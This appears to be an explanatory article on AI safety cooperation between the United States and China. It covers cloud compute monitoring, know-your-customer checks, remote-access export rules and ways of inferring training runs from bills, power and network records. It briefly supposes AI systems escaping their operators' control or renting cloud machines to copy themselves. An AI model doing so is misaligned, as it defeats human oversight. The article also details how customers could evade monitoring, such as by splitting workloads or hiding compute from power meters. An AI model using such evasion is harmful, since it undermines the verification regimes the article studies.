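# AI safety cooperation between rival powers: cloud monitoring, common standards and joint research

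## What rivals would share, and why they might

AI safety cooperation between rival powers is the effort by states competing to build artificial intelligence (AI), above all the United States and China, to limit dangers they share. An AI system that helps a terrorist or escapes its operators' control could do harm far from the country that built it. Proposals range from an emergency line between governments to outside checks on data centers. Several rely on cloud companies, which rent out computing power and record who uses it. Most proposals have never been put into practice, and others operate only within one country or among allies.

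### How developers build a model and serve it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with the program that applies them to an input. In training, a developer feeds the model data such as text or images and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. In inference, somebody runs the finished model, for example by typing a question for it to answer. Training and inference both require an enormous number of simple calculations, called operations, and both run on accelerators, which are chips that perform such calculations quickly. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia.

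The size of a training run is the total number of operations it performs, and developers have good reason to increase it. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) explain in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that a model's performance on its training task, such as predicting the next word of a text, rises predictably with the number of operations used to train it. Over the thirteen years before they wrote, the computing power used to train the leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million. A run at that scale uses tens of thousands of accelerators, housed in a data center that supplies power, cooling and fast connections.

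Few developers own such a building. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a data project by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google's own AI laboratory presumably runs mostly on Google's chips. A "compute provider" is a company that supplies computing power for AI, either to outside customers (cloud computing) or to its own AI teams. Heim, Fist and colleagues insist on this wide definition in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) because a developer with its own data centers could otherwise escape any rule by labelling its usage internal.

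A finished model reaches its users in one of two ways. The developer or a cloud company can run it on its own machines and let customers send requests through an API (application programming interface). Whoever runs the API can log requests, refuse some of them and cut off customers. The developer can instead publish the model's parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download this open-weight model, run it and alter it, and the developer cannot monitor or recall the copies.

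The chain runs from left to right:

| | Chip maker → | Data center (compute provider) → | Developer → | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Designs and sells accelerators | Houses the chips, rents them out or uses them itself | Trains the model and offers it | Sends requests |
| Can see | The direct buyer and the number of chips | Who pays, which chips run and when, how much data crosses the network | Its own code, training data and model; requests and answers, if it runs the API | Its own requests and the answers |
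| Cannot ordinarily see | Where chips go after a resale, or what they compute | A customer's code, training data or model | Who really stands behind an account; any use of a downloaded copy | The parameters, unless the model is open-weight |

These boundaries are less clear in practice because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also host APIs for other companies' models. The same firm may know only how much electricity and how many chip hours one customer uses, but handle another customer's actual questions.

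### Why regulators look to the cloud

A government that wants to know who is building powerful AI could try to track data, algorithms or chips. Data and algorithms are hard to track because they are files that anyone can copy. Chips are physical objects, and Heim, Anderljung and Belfield point out that a large cluster is hard to hide, that a supplier can withhold chips from a particular buyer, and that engineers can count chips and measure their use.

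Monitors would also have few companies to watch. Nvidia controls over 80% of the accelerator market, according to *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a weekly chart from the bank MUFG. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the manufacture of advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines essential to it. A handful of cloud companies own most of the finished chips.

Governments already rely on banks to check identities and keep records to stop money laundering, and on airlines to check passengers and refuse some of them. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to do comparable work by protecting models from theft, keeping records of large-scale use, verifying what customers claim, and in some cases withdrawing service. They think billing data and basic hardware records would probably show whether a customer is training a large model and how many operations it has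 used. These records would not show what data went into the model or whether the developer had run a particular safety test. The provider would need the customer's code and data to check those things, or new techniques for proving them without revealing the code and data.

Advocates of cloud monitoring concede that it has limits. Better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so a threshold that covers today's most advanced models will miss equally capable ones later. Some powerful systems already need far less computing power than the largest models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took about a hundredth as many operations to train as GPT-4. And if only some countries impose the checks, customers can move to a provider in another. Cloud monitoring therefore suits only the few largest projects, and only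 as long as the largest models are also the most dangerous. It also puts commercially sensitive records within reach of governments, which is a problem at home and a much worse one when the government belongs to a rival.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

Cloud accelerators look fairly evenly spread among the large powers when counted by cloud region (a cluster of linked data centers). Oxford researchers examined nine American, Chinese and European companies and found 132 regions with AI accelerators, in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The United States had 26, China 22 and the European Union 27. Nine of the 33 countries had only hardware suited to inference.

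But a count of regions gives a small cluster the same weight as an enormous one. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, an earlier census by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, found that in October 2023 China had more regions with GPUs than the United States, 27 against 22. Eight of the American regions offered Nvidia's H100, then the most powerful chip for training common AI models, while none of the Chinese regions did.

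The distribution of computing power is far more lopsided when counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) converts the leading chips into the number of H100s with the same peak speed. On that measure, Epoch AI calculates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. All Chinese companies combined held just over 5%.

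Those figures imply that the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which Chinese companies own about 1 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centers have about 1.7 million, so a single American developer that owns very little hardware can use more computing power than all Chinese companies own combined.

The Chinese figure omits smuggled chips and remote access, which means renting chips in another country over a network. Epoch AI cites an estimate, which it warns is uncertain, that over 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. That would add roughly a tenth to the Chinese stock. Remote access matters more for cloud monitoring, because rented chips abroad are the ones whose use a foreign compute provider could observe.

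Estimates also disagree. A MUFG chart that credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve gives the United States about 75% of frontier computing power and China 15%. The chart sorts by country and Epoch AI's figure by the owner's nationality, so the two need not match. Still, a threefold difference for China is a reason to treat all these numbers as rough. Both estimates put the United States ahead, and Chinese chip production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

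A state has jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and may also bind its own companies when they act abroad, so location and ownership matter separately. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines ownership using a sample of 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, collected up to late 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, accounting for 48% of the total value, while Chinese companies operated 8%, accounting for 5%.

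The same paper cites an industry estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American firms also run 48% of the remaining 46%, which adds another 22 points, the US government has some legal claim on about 76% of the total. This figure is crude because it uses investment as a proxy for capacity and counts planned projects as finished. The sample also covers China poorly, which inflates the American share, and more than a third of the sample by value has no identifiable operator, which may deflate it.

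The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. The American government therefore has a legal claim to the data of a Chinese developer that rents chips from an American company in a third country, and the Chinese government has one to the data of Alibaba's and Tencent's customers. A legal claim is weaker than control, though, because the company may resist and the host country may object.

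Cloud monitoring would be a lopsided bargain for rivals. American cloud companies could report on much of the world, including Chinese firms that rent computing power abroad, but almost nothing about the chips that Chinese companies own, most of which are probably in China. Only Chinese compute providers hold those records, and a foreign government would have to decide whether to believe them. China would be asked to let firms that answer to Washington scrutinize its companies, and it could observe much less in return.

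### Parallel promises and joint work

Some forms of cooperation require less of the parties than this. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides cooperation into coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue agreed goals separately, and collaboration, in which they work together. The paper's example of coordination is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed common intentions for the design and use of AI but set up no joint effort to carry them out. Its example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

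Coordination takes few resources and reveals little about either side's technology, so a partner can rarely tell whether the other has kept its word. Collaboration gives each side more direct knowledge, but requires each to give the other access to its people, methods or systems. The British and American institutes could grant that access because their countries are allies.

### Four reasons to help a rival

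A state sometimes has little choice but to help a competitor, because no country can contain some dangers alone. Criminals who move money across borders are a common example, and Bucknall and colleagues mention American and Chinese agreements to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency. AI raises the same difficulty when a system built in one country can cause damage in another, since even the strictest domestic law does not protect a country from a careless developer abroad.

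A state that leads in a technology may also want its rival to handle that technology safely. The classic example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming or launching a nuclear weapon. President Kennedy ordered these locks for all American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been as deadly to Americans as an intended one, so the United States had reason to want locks on Soviet weapons too. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, and could do so because the early locks were simple enough to explain without exposing secrets about the weapons.

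The date is doubtful because another account places the American offer in 1971. In that account, the Soviet Union then developed a similar system. An informal disclosure in one decade could have preceded a formal offer in the next, but the two accounts are not enough to establish this. In both, Washington offered a safety device to its main adversary in the middle of the Cold War.

But when China asked for information about the locks in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, saying that an answer would reveal too much about American weapon design. Pakistan also discussed the technology with the United States, but worried that an American lock might contain a kill switch. Sharing a lock therefore requires that the leading country can explain it without revealing how its weapons work, and that the recipient trusts it has no hidden function. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that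 a method for stopping AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval might qualify for sharing, provided that it revealed nothing sensitive. It is uncertain whether AI safety methods can be separated from the underlying technology as cleanly as an early combination lock could, and a method that also makes a model more useful plainly cannot.

Stability is another motive. Two states that cannot see what the other is doing may prepare for the worst and frighten each other into a crisis neither wanted. Regular contact and agreed observation, such as the unarmed surveillance flights of the Open Skies Treaty, reduce that risk even between governments that expect to remain adversaries. Of the four motives, this one requires the least goodwill, because both sides need only prefer accurate information to alarming guesses.

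Rivals sometimes cooperate because a project is too expensive for one country or needs skills that no single country has. The International Space Station combines the abilities of several space agencies, including those of the United States and Russia. ITER, an experimental nuclear fusion reactor, spreads its costs and engineering problems across a group that includes rival powers. It is nine years behind schedule, and Bucknall and colleagues note that private fusion companies are on track to overtake it.

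Shared cost is the weakest of these arguments for AI. Investment in the field is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, and the companies and governments funding it want the results for themselves. Sharing the cost of safety research is more plausible, since a finding that prevents accidents is just as useful when a rival has it too. Even there, the stronger motive is the one behind the nuclear locks, which is that an accident on the other side would hurt both.

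### The position in October 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Earlier, in November 2024, their leaders agreed that humans would keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries have not agreed to monitor each other's AI, and no arrangement gives either government access to the records of the other's compute providers.

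## Identifying cloud customers across borders

A government that wanted to use cloud records for safety would start by identifying the customer. This can be difficult because a company registered in Singapore can rent computers in Malaysia on behalf of an owner in Beijing. Banks deal with the same problem through know-your-customer checks, which verify who a customer is and who owns or controls it. Microsoft proposed similar checks for AI computing, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how they could work.

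### The check, step by step

A provider first has to decide whom to check. Egan and Heim would exempt most customers by setting a threshold in total computing operations, initially about the number used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023. The provider can keep a running total from its billing records, set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and finish the check before the customer reaches it. Few customers would reach it unexpectedly, because clusters of thousands of accelerators are scarce and anyone who wants one usually has to book ahead and negotiate a contract worth tens of millions of dollars.

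The customer then provides proof of incorporation, its registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors, board members and senior managers. For key personnel, the provider also collects date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identity number. It checks all this against official registries.

Directors may answer to somebody else, so the provider also has to find the beneficial owners. US financial rules define a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over a company, or who owns or controls at least 25% of it, directly or indirectly. Because a beneficial owner must be an individual, if the shareholder is another company, the provider has to follow the chain of ownership until it reaches people.

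Egan and Heim list signs that a customer needs a closer look, including unclear funding, directors with current ties to research institutions in a country of concern, large flows of data to or from such a country, and a request for far more computing power than the leading models need. The provider would ask what the computers are for and whether the customer will sublet them. It would also search US government blacklists, especially the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

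The provider keeps checking customers after the contract begins. A customer may acquire a new owner, order more chips than its project needs, or claim to be serving a finished model when its usage looks like training. Technical records can help distinguish serving from training. The provider reports high-risk customers to the government, which may order the provider to suspend or end the service. A customer that reaches the threshold without completing the check loses access. The provider records each approval and refusal for later investigators. International standards require banks to keep customer records for at least five years.

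### What a customer can fake

The most reliable records are those the provider makes itself to build the cluster and bill the customer: the type of chip, the number of hours and how the chips are connected. A customer cannot alter these without breaking into the provider's systems.

Information that comes from the customer is less reliable. A named director may be a stand-in, and a genuine certificate of incorporation may belong to a shell company. A virtual private network can hide the country from which somebody connects. A payment shows which account the money left, but not who put it there. The statement of purpose is the easiest to falsify, because cloud companies promise customers privacy and some offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data.

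Ownership registers help identify cloud customers only if companies have to file with them. Egan and Heim expected a US register of beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, to make shell companies less useful. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies created in the United States from filing.

A customer can also split up its project to stay below the threshold. Bank customers did this when US law required banks to report transactions above $10,000, dividing large sums among several accounts or days. A developer could open several accounts with one provider, which would have a fair chance of noticing, or rent from several providers at once. Competing providers could detect this only by comparing customer lists, which antitrust law may restrict. A cryptographic method called private set intersection would let two providers find the customers they have in common without showing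 each other the rest.

### Failed attempts at an American rule

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify their customers' identities, to counter hackers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added that these companies would have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The order provisionally set the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion).

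In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed one rule to carry out both orders. It would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and to identify beneficial owners by the 25% test. Providers would also have had to keep the records for two years after an account closed or fell out of use, and to report a foreign customer's large training run within 15 days. The identity checks were broader than Egan and Heim's because they applied to foreign customers of any size.

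President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The identity checks were based on his own earlier order and could have gone ahead, but the Commerce Department appears never to have finalized them.

Congress has not filled the gap. A bill of July 2023 would have prohibited helping anyone in China or Macau use controlled chips remotely. A later bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export-control law to cover the use of a chip over a network as well as its shipment. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it was still a proposal in mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

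Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could therefore rent them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top cloud customer of Oracle and Google. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data center capacity, much of it for Chinese firms, and that this matched Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024. Officials discouraged this trade without banning it. In guidance from May 2025, they told chip sellers to treat cloud training for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

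### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted remote access to advanced chips in November 2026. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), refers to AI as "Super Intelligence" (SI), in line with a recent executive order. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which binds companies while the public can still comment. The comment period runs to 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

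The rule concerns companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo. These countries include China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea. Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data center that gives such companies a "significant volume" of computing power. The Bureau decides applications case by case.

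A significant volume means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 15,832. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 H100s or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s are enough to exceed the threshold. Data centers that share work over a network count as one.

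This threshold is far lower than the one in Executive Order 14110. A customer just below the Bureau's threshold, running its chips at 40% of peak speed, would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The Bureau chose a level that denies useful capacity to Chinese companies in general, whereas the earlier proposals tried to identify the few largest training runs.

The rule requires a chip seller to obtain information about the data center's own customer checks, including whether people or companies in the listed countries own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. If the data center refuses or cannot answer, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. An American chip company may therefore hold details of a foreign data center's clients that the Bureau could inspect, even if those clients are local companies with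 no link to China. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers to the information.

Chips that are already abroad can fall under the rule if a data center later starts serving Chinese companies on this scale. Data centers that were doing so before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, the exemption comes with reporting requirements and does not cover systems that can generate new content.

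Separately, advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that somebody will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, but their suppliers must report shipments. Chips bound for about 40 countries already needed such licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

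The rule governs exports, so National Law Review concludes that it does not cover computing power rented from data centers inside the United States, where the chips have not left the country. On that reading, a Chinese company that lost its servers in Malaysia could in principle rent the same number in the United States from an American provider.

The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to regulate such services. The Bureau now calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones and claims that a 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals. Morrison Foerster calls such claims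 contestable. The Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

Beijing's response is uncertain, but it has retaliated against American export controls before. In September 2025 the United States extended its blacklist restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. China announced sweeping controls on rare earths the next month, and both governments then agreed to suspend their measures, which gives Beijing reason to think that pressure works. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the American rule until November 2026, and a notice listed in PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* extends that suspension.

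### Identity rules in China

China already requires cloud providers to obtain their customers' real identities, a rule the January 2024 proposal would have introduced in the United States for foreigners. The Chinese requirement comes from a law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, that covers cloud computing among other services. Providers must refuse service to customers who won't identify themselves. The requirement has no computing threshold, so it covers a student's website as well as a large AI cluster.

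The two systems have different purposes. Chinese law requires customers to be identified, mainly so that the police can trace fraud and other crimes. The American rule of November 2026 requires information on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters and how much computing power the customer gets. Neither requires information on whether the customer is building a dangerous model, and neither gives a foreign government any right to the information collected.

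### One customer with a Chinese shareholder

Suppose a firm registered in Singapore rents 20,000 H100s in a Malaysian data center to build what it describes as a shopping assistant. A Chinese technology company owns 30% of the firm, and a Singaporean family owns the rest. The cluster scores about 317 million units of processing performance, or 26 times the American limit. Its computing power equals about 2% of all the AI computing power Chinese companies own, and at 40% of peak speed it could perform 10^26 operations in about five months.

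| Check | What it would reveal | What Washington would want to know | What Beijing would want to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity papers | Registration in Singapore, names of directors | Whether a blacklist names any of them | Whether the file identifies Chinese citizens |
| Ownership | The 30% stake, if the provider asks for the whole chain | Who really controls the company | Whether the stake could cost the company its service |
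| Purpose and subletting | The claim about a shopping assistant | Whether the Chinese shareholder will receive the model | How much of its companies' plans American officials can read |
| Billing and cluster layout | 14.4 million chip-hours a month on connected chips | Whether the work is a large training run | How much Chinese capacity an American order could switch off |
| Continuing review | New owners, directors or orders | Whether control later passes to China | How long the service will last |

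Indirect ownership can defeat the ownership check. Suppose the Chinese company owns 30% of the Singaporean company, and the Chinese company's largest shareholder owns 40% of it. That person's indirect stake in the Singaporean company is 40% of 30%, or 12%, well below the 25% at which a shareholder counts as a beneficial owner. If the Singaporean company has to list only its beneficial owners, it might list nobody in China, unless somebody there exercises substantial control.

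Whether the deal needs an American licence is also unclear. The Chinese company is probably not the ultimate parent if it owns 30%, but probably would be if it owned 60%. The rule also covers computing power that an intermediary uses on behalf of a Chinese company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this includes a customer that trains or supplies models for one. The size of the stake therefore hardly matters if the Singaporean company sends the finished model to its Chinese shareholder, but no document in the file would establish that it intends to do so.

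The company could try to avoid the rule by dividing the work among at least 27 unconnected data centers, each with fewer than 758 chips, but it would then lose the fast connections that make a cluster useful for training a large model. Malaysia's government might also notice, since its trade minister has said that data centers will have to disclose chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

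### Selling access, selling chips or selling neither

If the company in this example answers truthfully, it may lose access to its computers. It would be better off restructuring its ownership, finding a provider that asks fewer questions or using Chinese chips. Two governments could use the same customer file to watch for dangerous projects, but one of them could also use it to cut off the other's companies. The customers that governments most need to monitor under a safety agreement therefore have the strongest reason to avoid it.

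Supporters of cutting them off reply that the danger comes from the computing power itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that Chinese and other restricted companies could use it to train models that help develop weapons, spy on other countries or attack computer networks. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026): "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy."

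Egan and Heim argued for renting out chips instead of selling them. A seller cannot recall a chip after export, and the buyer can combine it with others for any purpose. A provider that rents out chips can cut off access and knows how much each customer uses. Egan and Heim recommended refusing large-scale service to organisations on the Entity List unless they had a licence, while watching other Chinese customers to learn what the risks were. They warned that a complete ban would make American cloud companies lose business and push China to develop its own supply.

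A good objection to the first part of this argument is that a customer who has finished training a model and downloaded its parameters no longer needs the provider, which can switch off its chips but cannot take back the model. Monitoring is also better at measuring how much computing power a customer uses than at identifying what it is used for. The warning about Chinese supply is weaker in the short run too, because Huawei's output is still far behind Nvidia's.

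Denying Chinese developers cloud access weakens safety monitoring, because it removes them from the only large-scale records that Americans can inspect. Denial is the stronger policy for the next few years if the aim is to slow China down, but a government that mainly wants early warning of dangerous projects should prefer to keep these developers as customers.

American policy does not follow either argument consistently. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may reach half the volume that goes to American users, and the buyer must run rigorous customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. The United States would thus rely on a Chinese buyer to police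 chips in China, while it restricts rentals that a provider abroad could monitor and stop.

Licences could reconcile the two approaches. Because the Bureau reviews applications for overseas data centers individually, it could approve service to a Chinese company that accepted ownership checks, usage limits and perhaps safety tests. The company would then have something to gain from being identified. But it would still need to trust that officials would not use its records to design further restrictions, and the American government could later break any promise not to do so.

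### The banking model

Governments already have a common system of customer checks to combat money laundering. The G7, a group of rich democracies, founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. It publishes 40 recommendations, including rules for customer checks, which members write into their own laws. It also lists countries that fail to apply them, and members then check customers from those countries more closely. National financial intelligence units exchange information through a separate body, the Egmont Group, and no central office holds everybody's bank records. The group had 166 members when Egan and Heim proposed a similar organisation for AI computing.

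The model's most encouraging feature is that its members include both the United States and China, which means the two rivals already belong to a body that sets identity rules for private companies. China joined in 2007, and in November 2024 it opened its own register of beneficial owners, which also uses a 25% ownership test. Rivals can agree on definitions and leave each government to apply them at home. No two countries, even allies, have built such an identity system for computing power.

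Identifying cloud customers would cost less than financial compliance, on which institutions worldwide spent an estimated $274 billion in 2022, because those institutions check enormous numbers of customers, while a scheme that covered only heavy users of computing would check very few. Enforcement would be harder, because the US government could not fine Alibaba for a careless check in Shanghai. Fines mattered in banking: American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply.

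The Task Force can put pressure on a country because that country's banks need to do business with banks abroad. Egan and Heim suggest that the United States could ultimately enforce common computing rules by withholding chips. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it has little more to threaten China with. It could offer to relax the controls in return for compliance, but that would reopen the argument over whether to deny China those chips.

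Both governments usually want to stop money launderers, but the largest customers for computing power are companies that one government wants to promote and the other wants to hold back. Even cooperation against money laundering suffers when relations break down. The Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Common rules could work for customers whom neither government wants to protect, such as terrorists or criminals behind shell companies. Egan and Heim also mention an AI system that behaves like a computer worm and tries to rent more machines to copy itself. Providers could make this harder by requiring customers to be real legal entities with identifiable owners. Washington and Beijing could each impose that requirement on their own providers, keep the customer records at home and warn the other only when such a customer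 appeared. This would expose little about either country's companies, but neither government would learn anything about the other's largest training runs.

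## Detecting large training runs from cloud records

Even when a compute provider knows who its customer is, it has to work out what the customer is doing with the chips. The customer could be using a cluster of 100,000 accelerators to train a new model, answer questions for millions of users or simulate the weather. The provider normally has no access to the customer's code, so it has to infer the use from bills and from data collected by electricity meters, network equipment and the chips.

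### Four jobs for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As a securer, the provider protects its customers' models and data with locks, guards, firewalls and updated software. The usual measures would probably stop an opportunistic thief, but almost certainly not hackers working for a state. Rival governments don't need an agreement on this role, because each already wants to keep the other's spies out of its data centers.

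For billing, cloud providers already record who used which machines and for how long. After an accident, these records can also help investigators trace a harmful model back to its developer.

A verifier compares what a customer claims with what the machines are doing. A developer might claim to be training several models, each too small to report, and the provider would check whether the cluster's activity fits that description. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for low-risk customers and continuous monitoring for the others.

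An enforcer can refuse service, slow a job down or stop it until the developer has the necessary approval. Providers can already shut off a whole account, but they can't yet block a particular model because they would have to look at the customer's code to recognise it.

Verification is the least developed of these roles. It depends mainly on compute accounting, which estimates how many operations a job has used, and workload classification, which infers whether the job is training a model, running one or doing something else. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that the industry often collects the technical data both techniques need, in order to improve its services. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research based on such data, so companies in both the United States and China know how to gather it, but no government has asked them to do so for a rival power.

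### What each record reveals

| Record | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | Type and number of chips, hours of use, whether a fast network connects them | Whether the chips were busy, and with what |
| Power use | Whether the chips are working or idle, and the rhythm of the work | The exact number of operations |
| Network traffic | Which machines share a job, and how much data enters and leaves | What the data contains |
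| Chip utilisation | How hard the processors and memory are working | Which model is running, and for what purpose |
| Code and data | The model's design, its training data, any safety tests | Very little, but the provider does not normally see them |

A customer can reorganise a job to change its power, traffic and utilisation patterns, but not its bills. This usually slows the work down.

Training leaves a pattern in power use because the chips have to work in step. Each chip processes a different portion of the data, then they all exchange corrections and update the model's parameters before starting the next round. Power use rises while the chips calculate and dips while they communicate, roughly once a second. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, power use across the data center jumped by tens of megawatts at a time, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*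 (2025).

Inference processes each user's question independently, so the chips exchange much less data than they do in training. *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that a large data center has a backend network, which carries traffic between chips during training, and a frontend network, which brings in training data and carries saved copies of the model to storage. A big training run fills the backend network but exchanges little data with the internet, while a chatbot service exchanges data with outside users all day.

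Readings from the chips are harder to interpret. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) used them to sort jobs by whether calculation or memory speed limited performance. Memory speed is usually the limit when a language model generates an answer, but processing a long question requires intensive calculation, much as training does. A provider that looked only at how hard the chips were working could therefore confuse processing long questions with training.

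A provider could not tell from these records whether a model is training on novels or virus genomes, so governments that rely on them are using the size of a training run as a stand-in for danger. The usual reason, given in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), is that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before.

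### Counting operations

The basic formula for compute accounting is:

operations = chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110. This assumes that the chips run at about 40% of their peak speed, since they are idle much of the time while they wait for data or for other chips. Each chip then performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and the cluster performs 4 × 10^19, so it reaches the threshold in 2.5 million seconds.

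The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its bills, but it has to assume or measure what fraction of their peak speed the chips ran at. The same bill implies 7.4 × 10^25 operations at 30% of peak, which is below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10^26 at 50%, which is above it. Bills still set an upper limit, because the cluster could not have performed more than 2.5 × 10^26 operations even at full speed. The provider can narrow the range by reading counters on the chips that record how many instructions they have carried out.

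Even specialists can get this arithmetic wrong. Heim and colleagues write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of peak performance to reach 10^26 operations. By the formula, that cluster would pass 10^26 operations after 57 days and reach about 1.6 × 10^26 by day 90. A regulator relying on the published figure would expect about a month more warning than it would get.

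Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an operation, or two rivals could count differently and each claim to be obeying the same rule. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. The peak speed of Nvidia's older A100 ranges from 19.5 trillion to 624 trillion operations per second, depending on the number format. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, if its network was also fast enough. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform 9.9 × 10^19 16-bit operations per second, just under that threshold, but it can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations, which puts it well over.

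Inspectors could also meter electricity, which seems simpler because every operation uses energy and they could install the meter without trusting the operator's software. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026) measured these variations on A100s and calculated how much undeclared work a meter might miss. In the worst case, it was 116% of what the machine could have done at full speed in the declared format. They also designed a schedule that matched the expected energy use and hid at least 41%. When the inspector had extra powers, such as rerunning the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell as low as 5.9%.

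If the same fractions held for 100,000 H100s running for 29 days, 41% would be 10^26 operations, enough to hide the entire training run in the example. Even 5.9% would be about 1.5 × 10^25. Power readings are therefore a poor way to count operations when the operator is trying to cheat.

### Telling training from other work

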